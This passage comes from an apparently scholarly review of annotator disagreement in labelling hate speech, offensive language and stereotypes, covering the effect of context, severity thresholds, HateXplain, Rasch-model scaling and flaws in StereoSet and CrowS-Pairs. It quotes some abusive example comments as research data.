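People often repeat abusive language when they object to it. Dorn and colleagues found that raters were more lenient towards outsiders who used a slur while quoting someone, recalling an incident, discussing the word or defending its targets. However, raters were also less sure about these posts, choosing "uncertain" 221 times when they assumed the author was an outsider, compared with 82 times for an insider. Once raters had assumed who was speaking, they seem to have also had to judge how the speaker was using the word.

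Counter-speech, a reply that challenges hate, can also look like hate when a rater sees it alone. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected 6,846 Reddit comments, each with the parent comment it replied to. One group of raters saw both comments and another saw only the reply, which they labelled as hate, counter-hate or neutral. Raters who saw only "You're a sick person" labelled it hate, while those who also saw the crude remark about incest that it answered labelled it counter-hate.

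Of the replies that raters labelled counter-hate when they saw the parent message, only 26% got the same label without it, while 55% were labelled neutral and 19% hate. The published percentages imply that about 38% of all labels differed between the two conditions.

This is probably not a typical rate, because Yu and colleagues searched for conversations containing hateful words. They also discarded the answers of the raters with the lowest competence scores in a statistical model, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. That removes careless raters, but it could also remove people who noticed a less common reading.

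### The comment before

Researchers who used ordinary comments found smaller effects of context. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Three raters judged each comment alone, and three others judged it with the parent comment and the discussion title. The final label differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it.

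Few labels changed because raters judged almost all the comments harmless with or without context. At least one of the two groups called 20 comments toxic, but they agreed on only seven of those, so the label changed for the other 13. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two groups of three raters would differ on a few comments even if they saw the same thing. Pavlopoulos and colleagues didn't measure how many.

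The "Keep the hell out" example comes from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), which also compared labels given with and without the parent comment, using 10,000 comments from news sites. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments when raters saw the parent. The share of raters who called a comment toxic changed more often, falling for 24.3% of comments and rising for 9.6%.

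Menini and colleagues found a larger drop on Twitter. Workers from the same pool labelled 8,018 tweets with and without the earlier tweets in the thread, about three months apart. They labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. Much of the difference seems to come from friendly swearing. For example, one user joked about ringing someone who had ignored an email, and another replied, "I'm fucking hanging up now." Alone, the reply looks like an angry end to a phone call. When raters could read the thread, the association between swear words and the "abusive" label fell from 0.77 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match.

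Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech*, point out that the Wikipedia study used different raters in each condition, and that the news-site study very likely did too. The news-site labels also came from two projects on different platforms. Any of these differences could change the labels. Their own experiment, the best controlled of the four, had the same ten trained students label 10,759 YouTube comments in both conditions. Two students labelled each comment in each condition, and no student saw the same comment twice.

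| Experiment | Comments | Labelled harmful without context | Labelled harmful with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250, Wikipedia | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Xenos and colleagues | about 10,000, news sites | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018, Twitter | 18% | 10% |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | 10,759, YouTube | 25.9% | 28.4% |

The news-site percentages in the table come from a later count in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026). If that count is right, at least five in six comments that the original raters called toxic lost the label, although the change of raters may explain part of that.

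Context can make raters more or less likely to call a comment violent, because it can reveal either a joke or a target. On YouTube, the line about drinking disinfectant appeared under a video from a progressive channel about a positive COVID-19 test on Mike Pence's staff, and both students who saw it there called it acceptable. One student who saw it without the video called it violent, as an incitement to self-harm. The reverse happened with "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb". Both students who saw the comment alone called it acceptable, while both who knew that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent.

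### Whether raters agree more

Giving raters more context changed their agreement only slightly in two studies, which suggests that missing context is not the main cause of disagreement. In the YouTube experiment, the students' median alpha rose from 0.582 to 0.617 when they could see the full discussion, which is still far from perfect agreement. The gain was larger for replies (0.548 to 0.600) than for comments that started a thread (0.607 to 0.617), as one would expect if replies depend more on what came before. On Wikipedia comments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found an alpha of 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it, though they calculated it on only 123 texts.

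This is partly because context can give a comment a second reading. "Great argument!" is plain praise by itself, but it may be sarcastic when it answers a comment calling someone "inherently stupid", though nothing in the exchange proves that it is. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also give the example of "nope, I don't think so". By itself this is a harmless disagreement, but as a reply to "might it be that I am sincere?" it is close to an accusation of lying.

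Context can also make both raters' labels more severe while leaving the gap between them the same size. One YouTube comment said that "the deep state" was behind everything and that its members "need to be purged". Without context, one student called it acceptable and the other offensive. When they saw that it was posted under a video from a channel known for disinformation, one called it offensive and the other violent. They now knew what kind of discussion the comment belonged to, but still disagreed over how bad it was, or perhaps over how literally to take "purged".

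### When the rater is a language model

Giving a model more context doesn't reliably help. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier detection systems and notes that generic context often made no difference or made performance worse. Well-chosen context, such as previous replies or an article's title, improved some systems.

Dorn and colleagues tried telling models about the author. Without that information, only 19% of the insiders' posts that LLaMA 2, an older open model, flagged as harmful were harmful according to the human raters. The figure was 18% when the prompt stated that the author was an insider, and 40% when it also included four worked examples explaining how the author's identity bears on the answer. Stating the author's identity apparently helped only when the prompt also explained how to use it.

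Current models have a different problem with replies. They are more likely to flag harmless comments that use the word "you". Yue and Vance compared seven language models' labels with human raters' labels on news-site comments. Among comments that the human majority had called non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% respectively. The wording was partly responsible. When Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies two or more levels down a thread, Haiku's rate of flagging them fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

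Replies further down a thread address someone as "you" more often, so Haiku flagged more of them at each level, while the human raters did not. Showing Haiku the parent comment slightly widened the gap between the two trends, from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level, even though the parent shows that "you" is only the person being answered. Disagreement between people and a model is therefore poor evidence that a comment is ambiguous, because the model may just be reacting to a pronoun.

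### Rare ambiguity or the wrong context

Small average effects show that few labels in a random sample of comments depend on the particular context the researchers supplied, not that ambiguity is rare. Most comments are harmless on any reading, so the average stays low even if context matters a lot for the rest. This probably explains why about 38% of labels changed in the Reddit conversations that Yu and colleagues found by searching for hateful words, but only about 5% did on Wikipedia and news sites.

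The parent comment is also often the wrong context, because it rarely shows whether the reply's author belongs to the group a slur refers to, or what a phrase means in that author's dialect. Ljubešić and colleagues noticed that the most extreme label changes, between "acceptable" and "violent", depended less on nearby replies than on the topic of the video and the discussion as a whole. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (Gao and Huang, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a reader of a news site wrote "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa" (misspelt Spanish for "no work, no beer"). The comment becomes a stereotype about Latino immigrants only when read with the article's headline, which was about work requirements for people who receive food stamps.

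Showing raters more of the conversation may help. In the Twitter experiment, the number of "abusive" labels fell by 42% when raters saw one earlier tweet and by 56% when they saw six or more. Menini and colleagues didn't vary the amount of context for the same tweet, so the larger drop may be due to long threads containing more banter. But when Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing more than one earlier comment, raters tended to ignore the context completely.

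Missing context can also go unnoticed when everyone makes the same guess, as a panel from Wisconsin might with "Cheesehead". The students who saw the comment about the bomb without the video agreed with each other, as did those who saw it with the video. Xenos and colleagues describe a reply in which a commenter asked whether the other person was "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". Without context, 70% of raters called the reply toxic. None did when they could see the comment it answered, which claimed that a group of people had destroyed their own country's environment and were "coming here to do the same".

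Comments like these are rare but somewhat predictable. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict how much seeing the parent comment would change a comment's toxicity score, and used it to pick 250 comments from about two million. When new raters labelled them in context, clearly more of these comments changed score than in a random sample of 250. Very few in either set changed by 70 percentage points or more.

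## Unclear lines between hateful, offensive and acceptable

Raters who have the context they need and read a post the same way can still label it differently, because they also have to decide how bad it is. Severity is a matter of degree, but a scheme with the labels "normal", "offensive" and "hateful" seems to divide it into three classes, with one cut-off where offensive begins and another where hateful begins.

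Raters can agree on how severe a post is and still label it differently if they draw the lines between labels in different places. Suppose three raters all place a post at 6 on a severity scale from 0 to 10. The first calls posts offensive from 3 and hateful from 5, so she labels it hateful. The second calls posts offensive from 4 and hateful from 8, so he labels it offensive. The third doesn't call anything below 7 offensive, so she labels it normal.

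Raters often disagree even when the labels are explicitly ordered by severity. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, analysed Instagram comments that five raters had each graded as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The raters could read the surrounding thread and consult written guidelines with examples. Among 9,553 comments that at least three of the five considered cyberbullying, all five chose the same grade for only 4.1%. Alpha for the choice between mild, moderate and severe was 0.19, not far above chance. The dataset doesn't record which rater gave each grade, so nobody can check whether some raters were consistently stricter or whether raters ranked the comments differently.

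The disagreement in *DisaBench* (2026) looks more like a pure difference in where raters set the cut-off for harm. Four raters judged how harmful prompts about disability were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. However, this correlation is based on category averages, so the raters could still have ranked many individual prompts in opposite orders.

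### Where raters disagree in HateXplain

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, argue that raters have different thresholds for what counts as hate. Their evidence comes from HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, found the posts by searching for a list of abusive terms, and had three paid online workers label each post hateful, offensive or normal.

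At least one rater disagreed with the others on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts set aside for training classifiers. In the smaller test set, 950 posts were disputed. The rate depended on which label had won the vote:

| Majority label | Posts | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 594 | 50.5% |
| Offensive | 548 | 67.9% |
| Normal | 782 | 35.5% |

All three raters labelled 405 of the disputed posts (42.6%) either hateful or offensive, but disagreed about which label applied.

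The high rate for offensive posts fits the idea that the three classes lie on one scale. Offensive is the middle class, so raters with different thresholds can call an offensive post normal or hateful, while the normal and hateful classes have only one neighbour each.

Muhumuza and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they describe disagreement as concentrated at the line between hateful and offensive. The statistical test they cite shows that the three rates in the table differ, not that raters disagree disproportionately often about this line. The counts do support the narrower claim that when the majority called a disputed post hateful or offensive, the one dissenter more often chose the other of those two labels (405 of 672 posts) than "normal" (267). In the 545 disputed posts other than those 405, at least one rater voted "normal".

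Muhumuza and colleagues don't break down the 545 posts by which labels the raters chose. If severity is all that matters, nearly all of these posts should be splits between offensive and normal. A split between hateful and normal, with nobody choosing offensive, would require raters whose cut-offs are far apart, because one rater's line for "offensive" would have to be above another's line for "hateful". In the full dataset, Mathew and colleagues found 919 posts, about one in 22, on which the three raters chose three different labels. Each of these would need the same wide gap between cut-offs, unless something else caused the split.

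### The highlighted words

Careless reading might explain the disputes instead. HateXplain can be used to check this because Mathew and colleagues also had people highlight the words that justified a label. Muhumuza and colleagues reasoned that someone who misread a post would highlight different words from someone who read it properly. For each pair of raters, they divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. If one person highlights "filthy immigrants" and another highlights "filthy immigrants everywhere", the overlap is two thirds.

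Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of more than half in the words they highlighted, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the raters mostly looked at the same evidence and judged it by different thresholds.

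The way Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights casts doubt on this conclusion. They counted the votes first, then asked people to highlight whatever justified the winning label. A rater who had voted "offensive" might therefore have been highlighting the words that made the post hateful. Mathew and colleagues also couldn't always get the original rater to do the highlighting, so some of it came from other people. If everyone is justifying the same label, their highlights should overlap about equally whether or not they voted the same way, which is what Muhumuza and colleagues found.

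Part of the overlap between annotators' highlights is due to chance. When Mathew and colleagues marked five random words in each post, three times, the average overlap between the random sets was 0.36, compared with 0.54 for the real highlights.

Even with better highlights, the test couldn't show whether raters disagree because they apply different cut-offs or because they read the text differently. The American and the Dutch rater who disagree about "William is such a Cheesehead!" would both highlight "Cheesehead", but they may not agree on what it means or why it matters.

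Three votes also can't show whether the dissenting annotator was strict or careless, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. HateXplain does seem to contain a fair number of mistakes. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a classifier had disagreed with the majority label, and found problems with 335. Some posts labelled normal contained insults aimed at a group. The researchers reviewed only these disagreements, so the true number of bad labels could be higher. But some of the problems they list are inconsistent lines between offensive and hateful, which may be differences of judgment rather than mistakes.

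### Three classifiers

Muhumuza and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the dataset, all built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first was trained on the majority labels. The second was trained on the share of votes for each label, so a post with two votes for hateful and one for offensive counted as two thirds hateful. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged those outputs. The table shows how often each classifier matched the majority label.

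| Test posts | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Split only between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Disputed, majority "hateful" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Disputed, majority "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

All three classifiers did much worse on disputed posts. The third performed worst overall and correctly labelled less than a quarter of the disputed offensive posts, but it was less confident when it was wrong. Its average confidence when it mislabelled posts split between hateful and offensive was 0.495, compared with 0.710 for the classifier trained on majority labels. Muhumuza and colleagues note that averaging the raters' separate outputs may remove the minority views that the design was supposed to keep.

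A classifier could score badly on disputed posts because the majority label depends on which raters were chosen. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a certain post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. If three randomly chosen raters split two to one, the majority label will be "hateful" 60% of the time and "offensive" 40% of the time. A classifier that always gave the answer most raters would give would therefore match the majority label on only 60% of such posts.

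That supports Muhumuza and colleagues' claim that the labels on these posts were never reliable, but not the claim about thresholds, because the labels would be just as unreliable if raters used different criteria or made random errors.

### Worse, or a different kind of thing?

Hateful speech may differ from offensive speech in kind rather than degree. HateXplain's three classes come from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), which defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade its members. The definition leaves out some highly offensive language because people often use such language "in a qualitatively different manner". *CrowdCounter* (2024) reuses HateXplain's definitions, in which hate speech attacks people on the basis of attributes such as race, religion or gender, while offensive speech insults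 somebody with profanity or rude language. A rater who follows these definitions has to consider what the insult is about as well as how harsh it is.

Take two invented posts:

- P: "Belgians are all a bit dishonest."
- Q: "I hope you choke, you worthless piece of filth."

A rater who judges by severity will call Q hateful and P offensive at most. A rater who judges by target will call P hateful, because it is about a nationality, and Q offensive, because it isn't about any group. Different cut-offs on a shared scale could not produce both sets of labels. The raters would be using different criteria, so their disagreement would come from ambiguity in the label.

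Other datasets make the target matter even more. In *HateDay* (2024), offensive tweets have no target by definition, so "I hate women" is hateful and "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is offensive. With long and strict guidelines, all three raters agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. The tweets were a random sample, so presumably most were easy to agree on as harmless. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses the same three classes and reports agreement of 0.50 by kappa, a measure that corrects for such easy agreement.

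Raters could reasonably read the instructions in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) as treating hate speech and offensive language either as separate categories or as two levels on one scale. The instructions say that a tweet can contain both, which fits separate categories because a tweet can't be at two levels of a scale at once. But they also define offensive language as language that falls short of hate speech, which makes it sound like the lower level.

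The target is also only one possible criterion. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five points that a definition of hate speech should settle: which groups count as targets, whether dominance matters, who the speaker is, what kind of negative reference the speaker makes to the group, and what consequences the speech might have. A definition could account for severity through the last two, but the other three aren't matters of degree.

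The posts in HateXplain suggest that its raters judged partly by target and partly by harshness. In hateful posts, the three content words they highlighted most often were terms for Black people, Jews and Muslims, which fits a rule about targets. In offensive posts they were "retarded", "bitch" and "white". But many offensive posts have targets too, most often women, Black people and gay people. One uses a slur to mock young lesbians on Twitter, and its majority label is "offensive", even though the definition of hate speech lists sexual orientation among its attributes. The raters may have thought the post wasn't harsh enough to be hateful, or some may have looked for a target and others for harshness.

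Raters can also use competing criteria to separate offensive from acceptable. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, describe a tweet that criticises men who call their girlfriends "bitches and hoes". Three raters said the tweet was not offensive, two said it was, and none chose "maybe". Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some raters reacted to the words and others to the writer's intent.

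They measure such standoffs with an "opposition index", which is

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

where the three P's are the shares of raters at the low end, at the high end and in the middle. The index is 1 when half the raters are at each end, and 0 when at least one end is empty. The tweet about girlfriends scores 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. If one rater had answered no, three maybe and one yes, it would have scored 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

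A high score is some reason to suspect that raters are using two different criteria, since raters who share a scale and differ only in cut-off would probably give a few middle answers. But the evidence is weak with five raters, and "maybe" isn't really a middle degree of offensiveness. Someone who finds a tweet slightly offensive may be quite sure that it is offensive, and answer "yes".

### Measuring how strict each rater is

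Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, replaced the single question about hate speech with narrower ones that separate a comment's target from its severity. A rater first says whether the comment is directed at or about people because of their race, religion, gender or a similar attribute. If it isn't, the rater skips most of the other questions. If it is, the rater answers questions about how the comment treats the group, such as whether it is disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising, or calls for violence or mass killing. The scale has ten questions, including a yes-or-no question about hate speech added for comparison. The question about the target isn't on the scale, so a comment's score mostly reflects how bad it is rather than whom it is about.

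They then fitted a Rasch model, a type of model that psychologists developed for tests. In an exam, a student's chance of getting a question right depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the comment takes the place of the student, and the rater is like an examiner who may be strict or lenient. With β for the comment's position and θ for the rater's cut-off, as in the mixture model, the formula is

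log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = β − θ − δ − τ_k

The left side compares the chance that the rater picks answer k with the chance of the next milder answer, for example "strongly agree" with "agree". The question's difficulty, δ, is high if only very hateful comments get a yes. The last term, τ_k, allows some steps between answers to be harder than others. Kennedy and colleagues call θ the rater's severity, as in a severe examiner. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that a more severe rater is less likely to find a comment hateful.

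One scored comment was "Learn the fucking language you fucking useless immigrant." Its position was 1.18, and the yes-or-no question about hate speech had a difficulty of 0.86. If we leave out τ, a rater with a severity of 0 has a log-odds of 1.18 − 0.86 = 0.32, or a 58% chance of answering yes. The chance is 34% for a rater one unit stricter and 79% for a rater one unit more lenient, although the comment's position is the same for all three raters.

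A rater may answer no often because they are strict or because they happened to get mild comments, and estimating their severity requires distinguishing the two. Kennedy and colleagues therefore had raters judge overlapping sets of comments. They collected about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, oversampling hateful and supportive ones, and recruited 11,143 raters in the United States. Each rater judged 26 comments, including six from a small shared reference set. The reference comments received between 500 and 1,200 ratings each, and most other comments received about four.

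### What the scale looks like

The questions' difficulty rose with the severity of the speech they described, from −0.94 for insulting a group to 0.61 for dehumanising it, 2.22 for calling for violence and 3.11 for calling for mass killing. The question that asked directly about hate speech had a difficulty of 0.86, just above the questions on dehumanising and humiliating a group. Roughly, the raters needed more than an insult to call something hate speech, but much less than a call for violence.

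The scores were also consistent, with a reliability of 0.94 out of 1, and the answers to every question fitted the model within the usual limits. The share of raters who called a comment hate speech was a poor substitute for its score. It explained only 36% of the variation in scores, though the share was imprecise because most comments had only about four votes.

Neighbouring levels of severity were harder to tell apart. Kennedy and colleagues had sorted the reference comments into eight levels in advance, from supportive to genocidal. The average score rose from each level to the next, but hostile comments scored almost as high as dehumanising ones, and violent comments almost as high as genocidal ones. Raters also used answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" inconsistently, so Kennedy and colleagues merged some answers, reducing the questions about violence and mass killing from five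 possible answers to two.

Sachdeva and colleagues later published the individual ratings and measured how far raters agreed. Before the merging, alpha was below 0.5 for each question about how a comment treats a group and above 0.6 for every kind of target except age. Raters therefore agreed more on whom a comment was about than on how bad it was, which makes it less likely that disputes over hate speech come mainly from failing to spot the target. But two raters who both see that a post is about Belgians can still disagree over whether that matters for the label "hateful".

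### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that severity explains why raters disagree, so none of this shows that it does. The model has only one ranking of the comments, like a mixture model with a single group. If half the raters ranked P above Q and the other half ranked Q above P, it would treat the contradictions as noise.

Noise of that kind should at least make the model fit badly. *Rating the Raters* sets out the Rasch tradition's rule that a poor fit is information about the questions, the raters or the concept, and that researchers shouldn't adjust the model to remove it. Kennedy and colleagues did not adjust the model, but they excluded 31.6% of the raters, some because their answers were much more or much less erratic than the model predicted. Others had finished too fast, appeared to be outside the United States, or hardly ever marked a target, although every rater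 had been given several comments with one.

Most of the removed raters were probably careless. However, a careful rater who judged comments by an unusual criterion would also appear erratic under the model and could have been removed too. The good fit of the remaining answers is therefore weaker evidence for a single scale than it seems. It is hard to say how much weaker, since the limits were loose and a rater with a mildly different ranking would have been kept.

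A rater's severity may not be a single number either. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the same data and found that raters were more likely to see signs of hate in comments about their own racial group. Such a rater is lenient about some comments and strict about others, which can reverse the order of two comments just as a second criterion can. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises models of this family for usually holding a rater's severity constant across cases and over the course of the work, and offers a version that lets it vary. That is more realistic, but it makes severity a weaker explanation, because a cut-off that can differ for every comment can account for any set of labels.

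### What severity alone would have to explain

If raters in HateXplain disagreed only because their cut-offs differed, their "hateful" labels would be nested, like those of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, apart from slips. P and Q would be a good test of this because they separate harshness from having a target. If cut-offs were the only difference, raters who called P hateful would nearly always call Q hateful too.

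If raters differed only in how severe a post must be before they call it hateful, each rater's threshold should be about the same for most topics. Someone who needs a lot of severity before calling a post about Muslims hateful should need about as much for a post about women. Once we adjust for these thresholds, the remaining disagreement should look random, without the same few raters always on the same side.

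HateXplain records which rater gave each label, but the labels are spread too thinly to look for these patterns in practice. If the 253 raters whom Mathew and colleagues selected shared the work equally, each labelled about 240 posts, and any two had only about two posts in common. A Rasch model could still estimate how strict the raters were by linking them through other raters, but with three votes per post it would have little chance of detecting any second ranking.

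## Why stereotype labels are both ambiguous and vague

People who disagree about what counts as hateful can still agree that a harsher comment is more likely to qualify, but stereotypes have no such obvious scale. A rater asked whether a text contains a stereotype could be judging whether the text generalises about a group, whether the belief is widely held, whether it does harm, or whether the writer believes it.

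The sentence "My aunt thinks all Germans are punctual, but she has never met my husband" contains a generalisation, since the aunt gives every German the same trait. The belief is widely held, or at least widely known. But it is probably harmless, and the writer doesn't endorse it, because the joke is that her German husband is always late. The first two features count towards labelling the sentence a stereotype and the last two count against it, but the rater has to give a single answer.

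"People from Ghent never return library books" gets a different set of answers:

| Question | The aunt and the Germans | Ghent's library books |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain a generalisation about a group? | yes | yes |
| Is the belief widely held? | yes | no |
| Is it harmful? | probably not | slightly |
| Does the writer endorse it? | no | yes |

Raters who judge by how widely a belief is held will find a stereotype only in the sentence about Germans, while those who judge by endorsement will find one only in the sentence about Ghent. Raters who used the same criterion with different cut-offs could not disagree in this way, so the label is ambiguous.

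Published definitions differ on the same points. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021) defines a stereotype as "an over-generalized belief about a particular group of people", which would include the remark about Ghent. *StereoDetect* (2025) requires the overgeneralisation to be "majorly endorsed in a society", which would exclude the remark. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) notes that some definitions focus on negative sentiment, but its own definition also covers neutral and flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that an ethnic group is a "model minority".

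Endorsement gets less attention in definitions, but it matters to anyone who wants to know a text's purpose. *FairTransNLP*, by Rosso, Taulé and colleagues, describes EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism. In a separate task on endorsement, systems have to tell whether a message is sexist itself, reports someone else's sexism or criticises it. In one example, a teacher reports that a young pupil couldn't believe he had lost a race to a girl.

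### How general, how widely held, how implicit

Suppose a dataset builder tells raters to consider only whether a text generalises about a group. They still have to decide how general it must be:

- "All Germans are punctual."
- "Germans tend to be punctual."
- "On average, Germans arrive earlier than Italians."
- "The Germans in my office are punctual."

Nearly everyone would count the sentence with "all" as a stereotype, but people could reasonably draw the line anywhere after that. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages that may bias newspaper readers, treats "Immigrants tend to..." as a sign of stereotyping but exempts properly hedged claims, such as those with "on average". *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) requires only that a text extend an attribute beyond an individual, and it has a category for statistical and generic claims. Under that rule, the "on average" sentence seems to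 qualify, and perhaps even the one about the office.

Language models can also differ in how they apply stereotype labels. In *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026), two models judged whether sentences asserted a stereotype about human beings. They agreed on 90% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.80, but Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than GPT-5.1 to label broad remarks about people as stereotypes, even in product descriptions. Gemini seems to have applied a lower cut-off for generality, although it may also have given less weight to the remark's purpose.

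If the builder asks instead whether a belief is widely held, raters need to know by whom and how widely. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025) therefore describes a stereotype partly by the people who hold it, its "perceivers", and the share of the population they make up. But no particular share is the obvious minimum for a belief to count as widely held. "Widely held" can also mean widely believed or widely known. Plenty of people know the stereotype that Germans are punctual, for example, without believing it.

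*BanglaBBQ* (2026) measured recognition by having native raters judge whether documented stereotypes were recognisable in Bangladesh and pointed to the intended group. For stereotypes about mental health, at least 90% of the answers picked the intended group, yet kappa was below 0.03, which can happen when nearly all the answers are the same.

Raters may also disagree about how much they can read into a text. To find a stereotype in "Rajeev will fix it, he's an excellent electrical engineer", a reader has to infer a group from the name, and then take the remark about one engineer as a hint about Indians in general. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) gives this sentence a score of 0.33 on one of its scales, and gives 0.56 to a sentence about a man who didn't expect to get sunburnt because he was black. A yes-or-no label would need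 a cut-off somewhere on that scale, but the meaning of "stereotype" doesn't determine where.

### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Researchers who built the early stereotype benchmarks often left these choices to the people writing the test sentences. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both consist of pairs of sentences, one supposedly more stereotypical than the other, and test which one a language model assigns a higher probability. A model gets the ideal score if it assigns the stereotypical sentence the higher probability in half the pairs.

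StereoSet keeps the group fixed and changes what the text attributes to it, while CrowS-Pairs changes the group. "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" takes its title from a StereoSet test that begins "I really like Norweigan salmon." The model then chooses between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars in the football team. StereoSet lists this as a test for a stereotype about race.

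Blodgett and colleagues didn't judge the benchmarks against a definition of their own. Four of them read about 100 tests from each sample and listed anything that made it unclear what a test measured, or how well. By their estimate, only 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence tests, none of its two-sentence tests and 3% of CrowS-Pairs were free of faults. (The best of the four benchmarks, which used templates written by researchers to test how models interpret pronouns, managed 58%.)

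An in-house editor then counted each kind of fault in the same samples. Blodgett's team did not sort the faults into ambiguity and vagueness, so the last column of the table applies that distinction to the main faults.

| Fault | StereoSet, single sentence | StereoSet, two sentences | CrowS-Pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unequal power between the groups (Scottish and American racehorses) | 16 | 20 | 8 | ambiguous label, some vagueness |
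| No relevant or harmful stereotype (a civil servant who is a "bee keeper at heart") | 17 | 11 | 12 | ambiguous label, some vagueness |
| Unclear what an "anti-stereotype" should be | 1 | 15 | 8 | ambiguous label |
| Group only hinted at (Julius or Tom) | 0 | 0 | 7 | ambiguous item |
| Sentences on different topics (Spain's economy, then bull-running) | 32 | 49 | 10 | mostly error |
| Groups or attributes that don't compare ("an Italian" or "a spoiled brat") | 39 | 5 | 8 | error |
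| Pair doesn't contrast a stereotype with anything (Bengali textiles are "rich" or "stimulating") | 6 | 1 | 33 | mostly error |
| Unnatural wording | 35 | 34 | 30 | error |
| Spelling and grammar | 17 | 9 | 4 | error |

The ambiguity comes from leaving "stereotype" undefined. A pair of sentences about racehorses might qualify if a stereotype only has to be a generalisation, but not if it has to involve a disadvantaged group. The opposite of a stereotype is also unclear, since it could be a negation, a contrary generalisation or a plain fact. This affects the score because a model that prefers a true statement to a stereotype may just know the fact.

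Vagueness is harder to find, because most of the faulty tests aren't borderline cases. It arises when someone has to judge harm or power, which are matters of degree. One StereoSet pair describes a mother as caring or mean. Blodgett and colleagues think the belief that mothers are more caring than fathers is harmful, but they don't think that associating mothers with being caring is harmful in itself. Another reader could use a lower threshold for harm and accept the pair. "Unnatural wording" is also a matter of degree, but deciding how unnatural is too unnatural is an editing decision, separate from whether the pair expresses a stereotype.

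Only about 22% of the faults the editor recorded in the three samples, including some not in the table, concern what a stereotype is. That figure is a little low because the editor accidentally counted cases where it was unclear whether a test was about a country or its people together with the sentences on different topics. But most of the other faults would remain under any definition, so a better definition would not have fixed the benchmarks.

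These problems are now well known. NYU MLL, the New York University group that built *CrowS-Pairs*, warns users on the project page of "significant issues with noise and reliability" in the dataset. Later projects have dealt with some of these problems. StereoDetect separates stereotypes from anti-stereotypes, and both from factual or false statements that don't overgeneralise. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tests image generators, raters first decide whether a claim is a real societal stereotype, then score from 0 to 5 how strongly an image reflects it.

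Raters can also reach decent agreement after some practice. For *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), three people labelled examples over several rounds, used their disagreements to improve the guidelines, and reached a kappa of 0.73 on 50 stereotype examples. This shows that they had learned to apply one project's definition in much the same way, but raters trained on a different definition could agree with each other just as well and still label the same examples differently from the first group.

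### Immigration stereotypes in Spanish

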